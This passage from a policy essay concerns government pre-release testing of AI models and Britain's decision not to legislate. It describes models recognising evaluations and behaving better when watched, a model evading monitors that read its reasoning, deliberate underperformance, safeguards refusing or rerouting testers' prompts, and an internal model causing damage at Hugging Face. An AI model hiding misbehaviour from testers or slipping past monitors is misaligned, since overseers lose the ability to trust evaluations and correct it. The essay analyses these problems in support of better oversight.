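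The exemption for open models is harder to defend on safety grounds. It covers the Chinese open-weight models that worry US officials most. CAISI assesses some of these models after release, but by then it can only issue a warning.

### Limits that apply to any tester

Government testers face the same scientific problems as companies and private auditors, and better laws would not solve them. The most awkward is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test. A model may detect that the company in a test scenario has no real customers, or that the task looks like one in a published benchmark. If it then behaves better than usual, the testers learn little about how it behaves when it isn't being observed.

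Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 10 per cent of real jobs but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, the testers will see violations in only 2 per cent of their runs. In general, the measured rate is (1 − *q*) × *r*, where *r* is the true rate and *q* is the share of tests the model recognises. Since nobody knows *q* exactly, the testers can't simply correct for it.

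In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues tested whether models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would correctly pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for a human baseline. Models have improved a great deal since. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quoted at length in November 2026, reported more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The second finding makes the first more worrying, because researchers mostly detect evaluation awareness by reading a model's reasoning.

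The problem affects tests of behaviour more than tests of ability. GPT-6.2 Astra got through AISI's hardest network, whatever it believed about the exercise. A model that recognises a test can lower its score by deliberately doing badly, but recognising the test can't make it more capable. High hacking scores are therefore still good evidence of danger, while good behaviour in a simulated office is becoming weaker evidence of safety.

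Testers can make the setting more realistic, but AISI's July tests show that a model with a real internet connection can harm real people. They can also look inside the model, as Anthropic did when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Its researchers suppressed some of the internal signals associated with recognising a test, and the model misbehaved more in some cases. American and British testers need the company's consent to get access to a model's internal workings, whereas the EU's AI Office can demand it.

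Abilities can also stay hidden because testers spent too little on the evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, went on sale with an "ultra" mode that works longer and delegates parts of a task, so an evaluator who tested only the standard mode would have underestimated what the product could do. Customers and criminals keep building new tools for a model after its release, so test results go out of date even if the model doesn't change. A law that required testing only before release would miss the abilities these tools add.

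Safeguards are similarly hard to test. Anthropic says its own staff, the American government, AISI and several private groups spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's protections before its launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, but Amazon's researchers found their narrow jailbreak within days. A failed search is reassuring only to the extent that people searched hard and cleverly, and far more people try after a launch than before it.

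Safeguards can also interfere with testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when independent groups tried to measure Fable 5, it refused some of their prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On one programming benchmark this happened every time, so these groups were partly measuring the wrong model. Testers need a version with the safeguards on, to see what customers can do, and one with them off, to see what someone who stole the weights could do. Companies have given AISI versions without safeguards, but they don't have to.

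Pre-release tests miss models that companies use internally without releasing them. OpenAI never planned to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so no rule tied to a release date would have covered it. Anthropic and OpenAI were also already using the unreleased models that found weaknesses in cryptography in December. Axios reported that under the August framework, officials asked companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. By then, a company's staff may have used the model for months. The limit on employees' access applies only during the review, which is too late to cover that earlier use.

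Testing at intervals during training and internal use would deal with this better than a single test before release. It would also be far more intrusive, since officials would see unfinished products and research plans. A reasonable compromise is to base the frequency of later tests on early results, so that testers rarely return to a model with little hacking ability.

### Britain's refusal to legislate

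Britain has the stronger of the two institutes and has so far decided not to give it legal powers. On 5 December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, called on developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before releasing them commercially, and compared this to safety checks on aircraft and medicines. The next day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests. According to Business Quarter, he argued that the United States and China develop almost all frontier AI, so a British law would do little to restrain it, and Britain could lose access to the models it needs to defend itself.

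The leading American labs have continued to sell their models in the EU since the AI Act's duties took effect. Britain has less bargaining power, because the EU has about 450 million people to Britain's 69 million, so a company would lose much more by leaving the EU. Some companies have also released products late in Europe or withheld them there. Meta, for example, kept some multimodal models out of the EU in 2024, citing regulatory uncertainty. A British mandate could therefore realistically delay releases, but companies seem unlikely to withhold their models from Britain entirely.

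Washington might also object, since resisting foreign regulation is one of CAISI's official duties, which makes Reynolds's worry more credible. But keeping its own rules light doesn't guarantee Britain access. It lost Fable 5 for 19 days in June without passing any law, because of a decision in Washington that the British government had no part in. It is also unclear whether foreign governments can be trusted partners under the secret August framework.

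Reynolds has a decent argument against a law that would make companies wait for British approval, which could lead them to launch elsewhere first. The argument is much weaker against a law requiring companies to give AISI the access that leading labs already grant it, because this would put very little burden on a cooperative company and would stop a less cooperative one from refusing.

The British government prefers an international agreement, which it calls the Manchester Compact and hopes to pursue when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has not ruled out acting at home before those talks end. For now, AISI needs a company's invitation to test its models, so a company that expects an embarrassing result can choose not to invite it.
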